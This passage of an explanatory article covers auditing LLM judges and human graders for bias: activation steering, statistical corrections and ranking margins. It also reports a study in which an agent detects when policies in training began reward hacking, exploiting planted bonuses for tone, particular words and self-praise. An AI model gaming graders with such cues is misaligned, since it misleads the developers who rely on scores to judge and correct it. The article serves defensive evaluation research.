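As an LLM processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the activations for the same answer with and without a cue, using pairs in which the cue had changed the score substantially. For each kind of cue, the differences pointed in a similar direction. They then changed the activations in one layer while the judge was scoring:

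new activations = old activations + strength × cue direction

For three unfavourable cues, adding the direction made the judge mark an ordinary answer down as if the cue were there. Subtracting it when the cue was present brought the score back close to normal. Random changes of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. The direction can therefore change the score, though the researchers don't claim that cues affect the score only in this way.

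A judge's activations can also show which verdicts to recheck. A simple statistical model used them to predict when an unfavourable cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. Given one answer that lost points and one that didn't, it identified the one that lost points 82% of the time on three benchmarks absent from its training data. An LLM given only the text did so 63% of the time. The method requires access to the judge's activations, and the researchers applied it to three fairly small open models. The predictor was also trained only on lowered scores, so it may not detect undeserved credit.

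### Checking scores against results

To measure how much a cue distorts grades in ordinary work, the auditor needs outputs whose quality is known independently of the grader. The auditor can run code against tests, have experts mark a legal draft, or check whether a customer had to write to support again. Faros AI used this kind of check when it compared scores on patches that had passed no tests, as did workplace researchers who compared supervisors' ratings with outcome measures.

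The auditor should randomly choose which outputs to verify. If the auditor checks only high-scoring outputs, the sample will contain poor outputs that the grader overrated but none of the good ones it underrated.

Verified outputs can also correct the other scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form:

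corrected average = judge's average on all outputs + average of (verified score − judge's score) on the checked outputs

Suppose a judge gives model A an average of 7.4 and model B an average of 7.0, but on the outputs that were checked, it scored A 0.7 too high and B 0.2 too high. The corrected averages are 6.7 and 6.8, so A's lead disappears. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 checked outputs, but a precise answer will often need many more.

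Researchers often skip the correction when a judge agrees well with people. Arawjo's simulations suggest this is a mistake, because for many measures of agreement, false positives were most common when agreement was almost perfect. This is probably because even a small constant bias becomes statistically significant when a judge has little random error. The correction also depends on what counts as verified. If the verified scores are the opinions of people who like confident answers, the corrected scores will still favour confident answers.

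### When to call two models tied

A cue distorts a ranking only if one model displays it more than the other. On the Bradley-Terry scale, model A's undeserved advantage over model B is roughly:

advantage = cue's weight × (share of A's answers with the cue − share of B's)

Suppose an audit with 195 pairs finds that the grader prefers answers that claim careful checking 60% of the time, a log-odds weight of 0.41. If 70% of model A's answers make the claim and 20% of model B's do, A gains an advantage of 0.20, enough to win 55% of comparisons even if the models are equally good. But the true preference could be as high as 67%, the upper end of the confidence interval, and A would then win 59%. A cautious developer would therefore treat a lead for A as a tie if its win rate is below 59%. With 780 pairs, the interval is narrower and this threshold falls to 57%.

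The comparison between the models is also uncertain. If A wins 62% of 500 comparisons, the 95% interval for its win rate starts at 57.7%. That clears the margin from the larger audit but not the one from the smaller audit. The margin applies only to A's lead. If B is ahead, the bias has worked against B, so its real lead is probably larger than the measured one.

When a grader gives scores, the gap between its scores for different models' equally bad outputs can serve as a margin. Arawjo's software handles chance differences by putting models that the data can't separate in the same rank band. A developer who reports bands should widen them to allow for any bias that remains after the correction.

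### Monitoring a training run

Even a careful audit may miss a cue that the policy later learns to exploit, so developers also need to monitor the policy's outputs during training. Wang and colleagues built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, an LLM agent that searches training logs for the start of reward hacking. They tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which the policy had learned to exploit a planted bonus. The agent received each output with its prompt, rubric, training step and total score, but not the separate clean score or bonus.

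The agent compares early and late outputs to find a suspicious habit, then measures how common the habit is at several steps. It keeps narrowing the search until it finds where the habit starts to spread, and reports that step with its evidence. The range in the table covers the onsets Wang and colleagues obtained with different thresholds.

| Tasks | Rewarded cue | Reference onset (range) | Agent's estimate |
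|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Structure | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

The errors add up to 120 steps, 82 of them from the structure run, where the habit spread gradually. Four estimates fell inside the range, and the other two were 5 and 6 steps early. Claude Code, a general coding agent using the same underlying model, had a total error of 198 steps. A simpler monitor that read three outputs at each of 16 steps detected nothing in three of the six runs, even when given the scores. The detection agent cost about five cents per run.

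These results come from searching completed logs, so they don't show how soon the agent would raise an alarm during training. They also don't show how often it would raise false alarms, because all six runs contained reward hacking. The agent sometimes found the right time but misidentified the behavior. In the tone run, it blamed padding with comments about the answer, but the bonus was for kind wishes.

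In a trial with another model, the agent compared only the first and last steps of a run and put the start of the habit at step 631 instead of 116. A person reading logs could easily make the same mistake, because a habit is most obvious after it has spread. Wang and colleagues recommend that auditors show outputs from before the habit appeared, the steps over which it spread, and later outputs that still earn a reward for it.

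### Auditing human graders

Human graders need a slightly different test, because anyone who sees two nearly identical answers side by side may guess what is being tested. Each version should go to a different grader, or to the same grader weeks apart, mixed in with ordinary work. Giving a grader the same unedited answer twice, without saying so, shows how consistent they are. One person will rarely grade enough pairs to estimate their individual bias, so the auditor usually has to pool results across graders and account for the fact that one person's verdicts tend to be similar.

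Wang and colleagues' check of their own onset dates is a good model for blinding. Five of the researchers practised on separate examples, then independently rated how clearly 120 outputs showed the rewarded habit. They saw the outputs in random order, without the training step, the reward or each other's ratings. Pairs of raters gave the same rating 85% of the time on average.

Graders who agree may still share a bias, so the auditor should also include answers with known errors and record how long each grade takes. At 240 words per minute, a 600-word answer takes two and a half minutes to read. Someone who grades it in 20 seconds has probably seen little besides its length, layout and opening, although an expert may spot a fatal error in the first line. To find out whether graders rely on cues because they can't check the content, the auditor can give a random half of them a reference answer.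 If the cues affect that half's grades less, reference answers are a suitable remedy; otherwise, the instructions need to change.

### What audits miss

An audit tests only the cues its designers chose. Several groups have used LLMs to search for more cues. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model and identified six suspicious preferences, including redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language. Arcuschin and colleagues had an LLM propose attributes after reading 30 applications, then tested the proposals on hundreds or thousands more. They found that the formality of the writing, which earlier manual studies of these tasks had not examined, affected some models' decisions.

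*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) had judges explain their own mistakes and asked a stronger model to suggest biases that might have caused them. It then added each suspected cue to wrong answers in a benchmark with known solutions. The search confirmed between 14 and 48 biases per judge, including a preference for novel information. It counted a bias as confirmed if the judge's error rate rose at all, so some of these may be noise. An auditor can still use such a search to extend the list of cues, as long as they test each new one on fresh pairs.

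Cues that run through a whole style are harder to test. Adding or removing comments hardly changed the scores given by Faros AI's judge, but the judge still seemed to favour some models' code. Testing the style means rewriting the entire output, which gives the rewriter many more chances to change its quality by accident. An LLM asked to make an answer more enthusiastic may drop a warning and not restore it when asked to reverse the change, so rewriting twice doesn't necessarily cancel such errors.

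Accidental changes in quality during rewriting matter less on tasks with a definite answer. If the auditor rewrites a wrong answer in a more enthusiastic style and confirms that its conclusion is still wrong, a grader of correctness should still reject it. Advice and creative writing have no definite answer to check, so the auditor needs several people to compare the versions and should treat a small effect with suspicion.
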